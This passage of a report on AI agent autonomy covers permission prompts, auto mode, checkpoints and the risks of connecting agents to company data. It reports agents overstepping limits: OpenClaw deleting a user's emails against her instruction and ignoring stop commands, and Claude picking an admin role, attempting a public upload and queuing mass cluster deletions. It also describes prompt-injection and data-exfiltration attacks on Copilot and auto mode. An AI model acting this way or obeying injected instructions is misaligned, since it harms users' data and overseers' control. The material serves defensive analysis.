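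People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so the rules settled very little. When the assistant asked, they usually approved. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, 133 followed a person's approval and 15 ran automatically.

Choosing "ask" doesn't fully explain the difference, since the other groups also had to respond to prompts about overreach. If the people with rules had approved those prompts as rarely as the people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than that group did. They did worse because they approved more of what they saw. Yan's data don't show why. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but there is no direct evidence for this, since participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

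Participants also contradicted themselves. Before the simulated day began, they had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. The people with rules received 56 prompts about overreach that they had said should never happen, and they approved 24 of them. People's answers at the moment of action may therefore reflect what seems reasonable while the agent is waiting, rather than what they really want.

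The experiment doesn't show how well automated review works when it can block actions, because the model could only approve or ask. If the model had refused the ten actions it asked about, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the actions the user needed. The study was also a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake.

People might write firmer rules if the categories were narrower. A user who won't allow every message may allow messages to one colleague. Yan suggests software could propose such a rule after several approvals. Proposing a rule is safer than silently learning from clicks, because the user sees the rule before it takes effect. For actions that can be undone, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

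### Checking at points during the task

People seem to want some involvement in an agent's work. In a study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people supervised agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person checked the work only at the end in some tasks, and also at points along the way in others. Afterward, 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that checkpoints had disrupted their work.

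Checkpoints also cut the average time people took from 265 seconds to 229, a reduction of 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the agent made an early mistake, because the user could correct it before the agent built on it. They saved only about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late.

Zhou and colleagues didn't compare checkpoints with approving every action, so the 81% doesn't show how people would have ranked the two. But in the small study they used to design the experiment, one person said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task alone.

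The participants also had good reason to want checkpoints, because almost every task contained a planted mistake. The researchers assumed that the image-editing agent, for example, would get 91% of its steps right, so it would have a 68% chance of making at least one mistake over 12 steps. An agent that got 99.5% of its steps right would have only a 6% chance, so most checks would find nothing and take more time than they saved. As agents improve, users may find checkpoints as tedious as prompts, even though a rare mistake could still do serious damage.

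Zhou and colleagues' method places checkpoints to save time, and might not put one before an irreversible action. They suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Interruption | Protection | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day | Strong if the user reads each one and the command reveals its effects | The user stops reading, or can't tell what the command will do |
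| Approve a plan | One pause before the work starts | Catches misunderstandings about the goal or approach | The plan omits a dangerous step, or the agent departs from it |
| Checkpoints | A few pauses during the work | Stops the agent from building on early mistakes | Permanent damage happens before the next checkpoint |
| Sandbox | Few prompts, but setup for each new capability | Keeps most damage inside an isolated environment | The user opens it to the network or real data to get the work done |
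| Automated review | Rare, apart from false alarms | Checks the hundredth command as closely as the first | It misjudges what the user agreed to, or can't see hidden effects |
| Bypass mode | Almost none | Only the agent's own judgment and whatever limits the user has set up separately | A mistake takes effect immediately |

No single option covers every kind of failure, so it makes sense to combine them. An agent could start by agreeing on a plan with the user, work in a sandbox when it can, and let automated review handle routine commands outside the sandbox. It would ask the user only when it can't tell what they meant or is about to do something permanent.

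Asking only before irreversible actions would probably mean very few prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its developer platform were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions would ask fewer than two times on average. The estimate relied on Claude's judgment of each call, and some jobs involve many more irreversible actions than others. An agent that sends customer emails all day would need another arrangement, such as approval for a batch of emails at once.

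The agent also has to recognize when it is unsure. In the same study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in about a third of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in only 11%. These numbers don't show whether it stopped at the right moments. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to ask questions just to avoid making risky edits. A vendor should therefore check whether the answers change what the agent does next.

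When the agent does ask, the prompt should contain the information the user needs to decide. For example, "This will delete 214 source files, and there is no backup" is more useful than "Run make clean?" because it tells most people enough to make a decision. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how. Caper's reports suggest that software can gather some of this information automatically, though Wu and colleagues gave the reports to a model and didn't test whether they help people.

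Plan approval needs a similar test. Users' willingness to reject plans is encouraging, but none of these studies checked whether users would notice a dangerous step planted in a plan. A vendor could repeat the experiment with paid testers, hiding the same dangerous action in a plan for some and in an ordinary permission prompt for others. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but we don't yet know whether they review them safely.

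### Whether people are rejecting safety

Most of the evidence suggests that people dislike prompts because prompts are a weak safeguard. Users who approve almost every command still reject many plans, interrupt agents more as they gain experience, and say they want better records and finer controls. Ignoring prompts can be reasonable, since a review that catches 13.6% of dangerous commands may take a programmer more time than it saves. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor about its own version of automated review, also argue that asking too often creates a safety problem because people stop reading the prompts.

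There is some evidence on the other side. Auto mode was available by April 2026, but in Anthropic's August figures a quarter of interactive sessions still started in bypass mode. Some of those users may have been working in a sandbox, where bypass mode was fairly safe. Others may not have known about auto mode or may not have wanted to pay for the extra processing, which Anthropic charged for until August. But some presumably knew the risk and didn't want any check.

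According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Users now have to choose bypass mode over a safeguard that rarely interrupts, so it should be easier to tell how many prefer to work without one. A vendor could count the sessions that still use bypass mode outside a sandbox and ask a sample of those users why. If they mention false alarms or blocked work, the vendor can improve the safeguard. If they say they don't mind the risk, the vendor still has to consider whose files, money and data the agent can reach.

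## Connecting agents to company data despite prompt injection

An agent's connectors largely determine what it can reach, and companies have practical reasons to add them. Suppose a customer emails a company to complain about being charged twice. An agent connected to the inbox, customer records, policy documents and code could find the order, confirm the second charge, check the refund rules, trace the fault in the payment software and reply.

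If a separate agent handles each system, an employee has to relay the facts from one agent to the next. At four minutes per complaint and 100 complaints a day, that takes more than six and a half hours. A single agent with read-only access to every system could work out what had happened, but a person would still have to issue the refund, fix the code and send the reply.

### Demand for connected agents

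According to Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027*, organizations use an average of 12 agents, and 96% of IT leaders say that success with agents depends on integration across systems. CIO Dive reports that the average organization in the same survey manages 957 applications but has connected only 27% of them. Isolated agents can duplicate each other's work, and they make employees more likely to use unauthorized tools. Salesforce sells software for connecting systems, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

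MIT Technology Review's custom-content arm surveyed 300 executives and got a similar answer. Le Fil IA's *Connecter les agents IA aux connaissances de l'entreprise* (2026) reports that only 34% of agent projects reach production on average, and that 55% of respondents called fragmented data a major challenge. Security and privacy fears were also among the main obstacles.

Many companies are giving agents authority before they have the controls to match. *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* (Martin, 2026) reports that 67% of organizations struggle with data security and access controls for AI. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. In that survey, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% said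 they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. So at least 35% of respondents have given agents that authority without full controls.

Employees also connect agents to company data themselves. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes people clicking "Allow" when a new assistant requests permission to read their work email, calendar and files. Most Microsoft 365 setups don't prevent this.

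### Why combinations are dangerous

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. An agent summarizing an inbox may therefore treat an instruction hidden in a stranger's email as a request from its user. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to exploit this weakness.

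The damage depends on what else the agent can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. A hidden instruction can trick an agent with all three into stealing data. If the agent lacks any one of them, the instruction may still fool it, but the agent can't complete the theft by itself.

Other harms require less. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can edit supplier records could change a supplier's bank details without sending anything out. Data can also leak without an attacker. Heaton recounts how Shane Mac, who runs a software company, gave an agent read-only access to his personal bank accounts and told it to report to him in a private chat called "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted his balances and biggest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. Mac had connected his work Slack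 to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections.

Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrap* that two people can run the same model and face very different risks. A read-only file policy may stop an attack that deletes files, while network access or stored passwords can allow an instruction to leak data to succeed. They studied third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to help an agent do a particular job. They cite an audit that found at least one critical risk in more than half of 13,728 public skills, though those risks included careless design as well as malice.

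Zhuang and colleagues built 91 tasks around malicious skills. Agents often did what the user asked while treating the harmful side effect as a normal part of the work.

### A harmless-looking connector

Suppose a company's agent answers employees' questions. It can read internal documents, customer records and an inbox, but it can't send anything outside the company. Someone suggests connecting the calendar so that the agent can also book meetings.

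The calendar contains few secrets, so the request looks harmless. But strangers can send invitations that the agent will read, and the agent can invite outside guests, who will see whatever it writes in the description. One way to see the effect is to count the routes by which data could leave:

Routes = private sources × untrusted sources × ways out

| What the agent can use | Private sources | Untrusted sources | Ways out | Routes |
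|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, customer records and inbox | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the calendar | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| The same, plus the calendar and web browsing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| The same, plus a calendar limited to internal guests | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the calendar also rejects invitations from outside. Web browsing counts as a way for data to leave because opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site.

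Before the change, a malicious email might have made the agent give an employee a wrong answer. Afterward, the same email could make it send customer records to a stranger in a calendar invitation. The stolen data wouldn't come from the calendar, so a reviewer who checked only the calendar's contents would miss the danger.

The number of routes out doesn't give the probability of a leak, because some routes are much easier to use than others and an attacker needs only one. The count is also complete only if the company knows every route, and finding them all is harder than it sounds.

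### How often attacks succeed

In July 2026, Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
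|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts in bypass mode, the 0.09% success rate is about two successful attacks in 2,160. Auto mode therefore had very few successful attacks to prevent, so its perfect score mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Automated review had a much clearer effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing successful attacks from about 137 to 42.

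Both agents in the test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the results don't cover the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. The test also didn't cover a new version of Auto-review that OpenAI had released by the time Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so none of the attacks was designed specifically to beat a model in the test.

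Even taken at face value, a score of zero doesn't rule out a real risk. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But ten runs of one scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the upper limit would rise to about 4%.

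Attackers can also send more emails at almost no cost, so even a low success rate per attempt can add up. The table shows the chance of at least one success if attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, which can raise or lower the risk. The 42 successes against Auto-review could have come from many scenarios that occasionally worked, or from about four that worked every time. In the second case, an attacker who found one of the four could keep using it.

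A later result shows that an agent's average resistance to attacks can be much higher than its resistance to the worst one. On August 27, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger reports that it works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code. This result is consistent with the earlier test, which measured average resistance to a fixed set of attacks, because Rehberger was looking for an attack that would work, as criminals would.

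OpenAI's tests also found that attacks hidden in content were harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks generated by an OpenAI model. These figures come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the probability of a breach at a particular company.

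Models have probably become more resistant to prompt injection. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's disclosure that persistent attackers got past its defenses more than half the time. That test was different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But Rehberger's result is a good reason not to connect an agent to everything just because it scores well on average.

### The breach at Vercel

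Broad access can be dangerous even if nobody tricks the agent. In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool an employee used (Vercel, 2026).

The tool came from Context AI, whose office software let agents build presentations and documents and act in users' other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attacker broke into Context AI's systems and apparently stole access tokens, which let an application use an account without the password. The attacker used one of these tokens to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and eventually read settings that customers had stored with Vercel. Such settings can include passwords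 and keys for other services.

Some of the loss from the employee's use of Context AI for office work therefore fell on other companies. These Vercel customers had never chosen the tool and probably hadn't heard of it, but after the breach Vercel told them to replace their keys.

Context AI had shut down the consumer product after detecting the intrusion in March, before it learned that Vercel was involved. Vercel strengthened its default protections for stored secrets and gave teams an overview of them. It closed the incident on October 16. Context AI noted that Vercel's Google settings had apparently allowed an employee to grant such broad access, so Vercel could have prevented the connection without relying on each employee's judgment.

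### Repeated flaws in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email, chats and files, shows how new abilities create new ways for data to leak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) described a flaw, since fixed by Microsoft, that let attackers steal data without the user clicking anything. In June 2026, another company disclosed SearchLeak, which required one click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Copilot ran with the signed-in user's full permissions, so an attacker effectively inherited that person's access to company data.

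The researchers who found EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more flaws on December 3, 2026, under the name ReLeak. In each case, when the user asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot read an email, even if the user had not opened it, and could follow the instructions inside. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the data could leave through images Copilot displayed, files it created or code it ran. Companies would value all of these abilities, and few buyers would realize that displaying an image can send data out.

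Microsoft had designed the code tool to run without network access, but the researchers got around the restriction. A buyer who used the product's documentation to list the ways data could leave Copilot would have missed this one.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed them on September 17, November 11 and November 15, the last about three months or more after Cato reported it. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they couldn't have fixed the flaws themselves. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Cato knows of no real attacks that used the flaws.

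It is unclear whether any of these flaws led companies to use Copilot less, but there are signs of caution about agents in general. In August 2026, 56% of companies with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the question was about changing systems rather than reading company data. Mac, however, disconnected everything after his agent posted his bank balances.

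### What a buyer can restrict

A buyer doesn't have to choose between full access and none.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, such as one mail folder | A hijacked agent reaching unrelated data | The agent can't answer questions that need the rest, and someone must expand its access for new jobs |
| Separate agents for private data and strangers' content | One agent having everything an attacker needs | Somebody has to build and maintain a safe way to pass information between them |
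| Approval before anything leaves the company | Leaks through the channels the company knows about | Replies wait for a person, and approval fatigue sets in if there are too many |
| Trusted sources only | Most attempts to plant instructions | The agent can't read customers' emails or the public web |
| Read-only access | Direct changes to records, code or money | People have to finish the work |

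For most companies, a good first step is to control where the agent can send data, because this still lets it read and combine information from several systems. The company can keep approvals manageable by requiring them only for messages to new recipients. If an agent sends 60 messages a day and five go to new addresses, an employee reviews only those five.

A familiar recipient isn't necessarily safe, though. A dishonest customer could try to get the agent to reply with someone else's records. Narrow permissions solve this better than approval does. The software can let the agent open only the file of the customer it is answering.

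Separate agents need separate connections to company data and a restricted way to communicate. If the agent that reads strangers' emails passes along a free-form summary, the summary may contain a malicious instruction. It is safer to pass only an order number and a complaint type chosen from a fixed list. The agent with access to customer records then never receives the stranger's words, but it may miss a request that doesn't fit the list.

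Trusting only certain sources works well for an agent that answers questions about the company handbook, but a customer service agent can't do its job without reading messages from strangers. Even internal documents can contain text copied from outside the company.

Vendors can supply some of these controls. Anthropic's auto mode should never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can also add their own rules. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it.

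These checks still depend partly on a model's judgment, which Rehberger's attack got past. Withholding a permission is harder to get around, because no instruction can make the agent use a permission it doesn't have. Restrictions enforced by ordinary software can also fail, as Copilot's code tool showed, so an agent with access to very sensitive data should have both kinds of protection.

Relying on employees to notice an attack makes less sense. VentureBeat quotes Willison as saying it isn't fair to ask people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions. In the Copilot attacks, the employee had asked an ordinary question and had no particular reason to suspect anything.

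### Signs of excess access

Access tends to grow because employees complain when an agent can't open something they need, but rarely complain about unnecessary access. Connections also stay in place after the job they were set up for is finished. SecurityBrief UK warns that links between company accounts and AI software often persist long after setup, largely unseen by security teams.

Agents can themselves grant broader access than requested. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch, but a hurried administrator might have been satisfied once the billing page opened.

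A company can look for a few signs:

- An agent has permission for everything in an account, though its job involves one folder or one type of record.
- Nobody can name the person responsible for a connection, or that person has left.
- Several agents share the same login or set of connections.
- The agent can contact people outside the company, but none of its tasks require it.
- An employee has connected an application that doesn't appear on the company's approved list.

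The most useful check is to compare the permissions an agent has with those it has used. If it has 30 permissions and used seven in the past three months, the company should review the other 23. A few may be for rare jobs, such as preparing the annual accounts, and the company can remove those and grant them again when needed. The company should also repeat the count of private sources, untrusted sources and ways for data to leave whenever someone adds a connector or the vendor adds a feature. Copilot's customers could have gained a new way for data to leave without adding a connector.

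## Matching autonomy to hobbyists, developers and companies

How much freedom an agent should have depends on who is using it and what it can access. Suppose three people each let an agent delete whatever they no longer need without asking first. One is tidying a downloads folder at home, another is clearing old experiments from a team's shared computers, and the third is removing inactive customers from a company database.

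Checking the agent's list of deletions before it deletes anything would take ten minutes, which costs $15 at $90 an hour. If the list has a 2% chance of including something important, and a check catches the mistake half the time, checking saves 1% of the possible loss on average.

| Cleanup task | Possible loss | Average saving from a check | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder with a backup | $50 | $0.50 | The hobbyist |
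| Shared computers | $3,000 | $30 | Mostly the colleague whose experiment disappears |
| Customer database | $200,000 | $2,000 | The company and its customers |

The hobbyist can reasonably skip the check, but the company should require it. On the shared computers, a check is worth twice the ten minutes it takes, but the developer who would spend that time gets little of the benefit.

Mistakes on this scale are plausible. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

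The three groups differ in other ways too:

| | Hobbyist | Developer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from autonomy | Chores done while they are away | Longer tasks with fewer interruptions | More output from many employees |
| Can lose | Email, files, passwords, savings | Unsaved work, an employer's trust | Customer data, live systems, contracts |
| Who else is exposed | Friends and anyone else in the inbox | Colleagues and users of the software | Customers, staff and other companies |
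| Who chooses the settings | The hobbyist | The developer, within the employer's limits | An administrator, for everyone |

### Personal agents at home

Many hobbyists run an agent on their own computer. The best-known such agent is OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025 that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, by August 2026. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so the number of users could be quite different.

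Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to someone's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted there, thinks a lot of people install it on their laptop without isolating it.

Ma and colleagues used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw by what each writer cared about and whether OpenClaw had supported or undermined it. OpenClaw met the writer's wishes 77.3% of the time in posts about the agent working independently, but mostly failed to in posts about supervising it. This suggests that hobbyists enjoy the agent's autonomy more than they enjoy supervising it, though Reddit posters aren't typical users and the posts can't show how often the agent causes harm.

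Some OpenClaw users have left their agents exposed to strangers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. Anyone who reached a misconfigured one could read the owner's stored passwords and months of private messages, or impersonate the owner to their contacts. This also affects friends and relatives who never chose to use OpenClaw, because the messages are theirs too. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of which attackers could take over through known flaws. These figures don't show how many installations were broken into.

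Even a computer's owner may not have chosen the agent running on it. Krebs on Security describes how an attack on the coding assistant Cline installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison, she also told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there. It had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys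 to her emails*.

Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent summarizes earlier parts of a long session to make room for more. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. She wasn't certain this was the only cause. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which made her overconfident. But that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it could not have revealed this problem. A copy of the full inbox would have been a better test.

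Afterward, the agent apologized and recorded a rule in its memory to get explicit approval in future. That rule is just another instruction the agent could lose or ignore, like the first one. With read-only access to the inbox, the agent could have made suggestions but not deleted anything.

Yue called it a rookie mistake, though an AI safety expert had made it while using the product for its advertised purpose. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, notes that the first promise on OpenClaw's website is that it "clears your inbox". If a specialist can this easily mistake an instruction for an enforced limit, most hobbyists probably will too.

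### What expertise changes for developers

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who corrected whom.

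| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actions Claude took per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words Claude wrote per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Sessions ending in verified success | 15% | About twice as many |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |

Experts therefore delegate more work with each instruction. But after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale added only about 9% more actions. That adds up to 41% over four steps, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Much of the gap seems to exist because experts do different work, rather than because they give an agent more freedom on the same task.

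Experts also recover better from problems. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. This makes it less worrying for experts to let an agent work unsupervised for longer. However, the study didn't measure harm, and "verified success" required a sign such as passing tests or a user's confirmation. Asking Claude to verify something also counted toward the expertise rating, so the study can't clearly show that experts are more careful.

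Job titles appear to be a poor basis for setting autonomy. A senior engineer counts as a novice when asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs.

Developers are also delegating different work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in operating software are more likely to affect other people right away.

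### Whether work makes people more careful

Developers have more reason to be careful at work than on a weekend project, and many probably are, since practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they checked important tasks more closely. But having an employer doesn't guarantee care. At Gusto, permission fatigue was pushing engineers toward skipping the checks.

The action may matter more than the setting. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5 on measures that included trust and the wish to approve the action first. The students were happy to let it find a file or plan a schedule. When it had to email a professor, average trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65. Checking a graded assignment before submission had higher stakes but didn't cause the same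 reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the agent's answer before relying on it.

Students also regretted actions that the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. The study was small and used invented documents and a test email account, so the ratings might differ with real stakes. Still, separate settings for "home" and "work" would not suit someone who wants the agent to search files freely but get approval for emails.

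### Why companies got the new default later

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans on August 14, 2026, arguing that automated review catches far more than people do when they click through prompts. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through Anthropic's developer platform or a cloud provider, had to opt in at first because Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change.

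That delay makes sense because one person who dislikes a new default can switch it off, but a company may have hundreds of employees and its own rules about what agents may do. Auto mode also sets aside some of those rules, such as any rule broad enough to let an agent run every Python program, because it would bypass the automated check.

Companies that waited to turn on auto mode weren't necessarily safer, though. If Anthropic's comparison with paid testers is a fair guide, the manual prompts they kept in the meantime were the weaker safeguard. The opt-in period protected administrators' authority, but not necessarily the company's data. Even with auto mode on, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

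In August, Anthropic expected to switch the remaining customers within about a month. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organizations switched, so at least some companies were still waiting. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes auto mode as the starting mode on every plan, so Claude Code may have switched before the other apps.

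OpenAI's Codex offers similar modes, but whoever installs OpenClaw usually has to set its limits too. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made setup easier but left the sandbox off by default, which suits a hobbyist who wants to start quickly better than a company. In March, the Chinese government made that decision for some users by restricting OpenClaw at state agencies and state-owned companies.

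### Differences within each group

A default that suits the average member of a group will annoy or endanger many others. Of the 34 people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action themselves, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete, and 22 refused. Of the 35 people who wrote rules in advance, 16 wanted the assistant to ask about all four kinds of action. For private information, 10 chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow".

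An agent could try to learn these differences, but it may apply what it learns in the wrong context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each user had preferences, such as when the assistant should act alone, and some of these differed between work and personal life. The users revealed their preferences through their reactions over four months of sessions.

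Agents that kept written notes chose the preferred behavior 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% without any memory. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, these agents applied the preference from one setting to the other in 26.9% of cases. An agent told to stop asking questions during a hobby project could therefore also stop asking them when it works on an employer's systems.

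Agents that were told the right preference for the situation chose correctly almost every time. Television characters can't show how much real people differ, but the result supports letting users state separate preferences for work and home rather than leaving the agent to infer them.

### A profile that favors speed over review

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether a stored preference for speed makes an agent easier to attack. They invented a solo developer who is always rushing toward a demo, and gave Claude Code two files describing how this person likes to work. In the files, the developer authorizes all destructive commands in advance, tells the agent to write passwords directly into code, and asks for reports as short as "done". The files also record the developer's irritation at being asked "are you sure" five times about a temporary branch.

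The attacks came from the malicious skills in AgentTrap's 91 tasks, not from the files, which contain no malicious instructions. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted the tasks with and without the profile.

| Result | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 33 | 31 |
| Agent blocked or refused it | 56 | 52 |
| Attack never began, or left no evidence | 0 | 7 |
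| Inconclusive | 2 | 1 |

With the profile, there were four fewer blocks but also fewer successful attacks. Among the attacks that either succeeded or were blocked, 37% succeeded in each version. Zhuang and colleagues treat the drop in blocks as direct evidence that standing preferences can change an agent's security. The profile may have changed how the agent worked, but these results don't show that it weakened the agent's resistance. They don't rule that out either, because the study tested only one model and the differences were small.

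The test also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes, which are the most obvious danger of such a profile. An agent with advance permission to delete anything can delete the wrong folder even when no malicious skill is involved.

### When other people bear the risk

The invented developer defends these preferences as "my own environment, my own risk". But in the same files, the developer tells the agent to commit passwords to the project's shared code "so the team stays in sync", and mentions a demo for investors. The developer evidently has colleagues and hopes to have customers. Real users can also overlook risks to other people, so a vendor shouldn't rely on a customer's own account of who is at risk.

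A product can follow people's preferences about tone, report length and routine questions with little risk. It can also let them skip checks on actions that they can undo or that could harm only them. When an action could seriously harm someone else, the preference should affect how the agent asks, for example by grouping several requests together, but shouldn't remove the check. Otherwise the vendor could blame the user's settings for any damage. Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted by Ahmed, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies similarly blame the algorithm.

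Software can sometimes detect that other people are involved. Auto mode already checks whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination. An agent could also check whether several people use a folder or whether an account belongs to an employer. It will sometimes guess wrong, since even a personal inbox contains other people's messages.

The strongest argument for giving in to impatient users is that they can leave. A hobbyist who finds Claude Code too cautious can install OpenClaw, turn off whatever protections it has, and put friends and colleagues at greater risk. Vendors therefore need safeguards that impatient people will tolerate. For cleanup tasks, the agent could move files and messages to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. This requires no prompts and uses only some extra storage, and Yue could have recovered her emails. A holding folder wouldn't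 work for a company that has to erase a customer's records immediately, so an administrator would need to be able to authorize permanent deletion for that task.

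## What company buyers can require of an agent

Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving Claude Code's prompts, but the security and legal staff thought it too dangerous to let them skip the prompts. Kai Zhou, a Nuro engineer, started building a compromise in which a small model reviewed each action, approved the routine 90%, and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Zhou shelved the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode.

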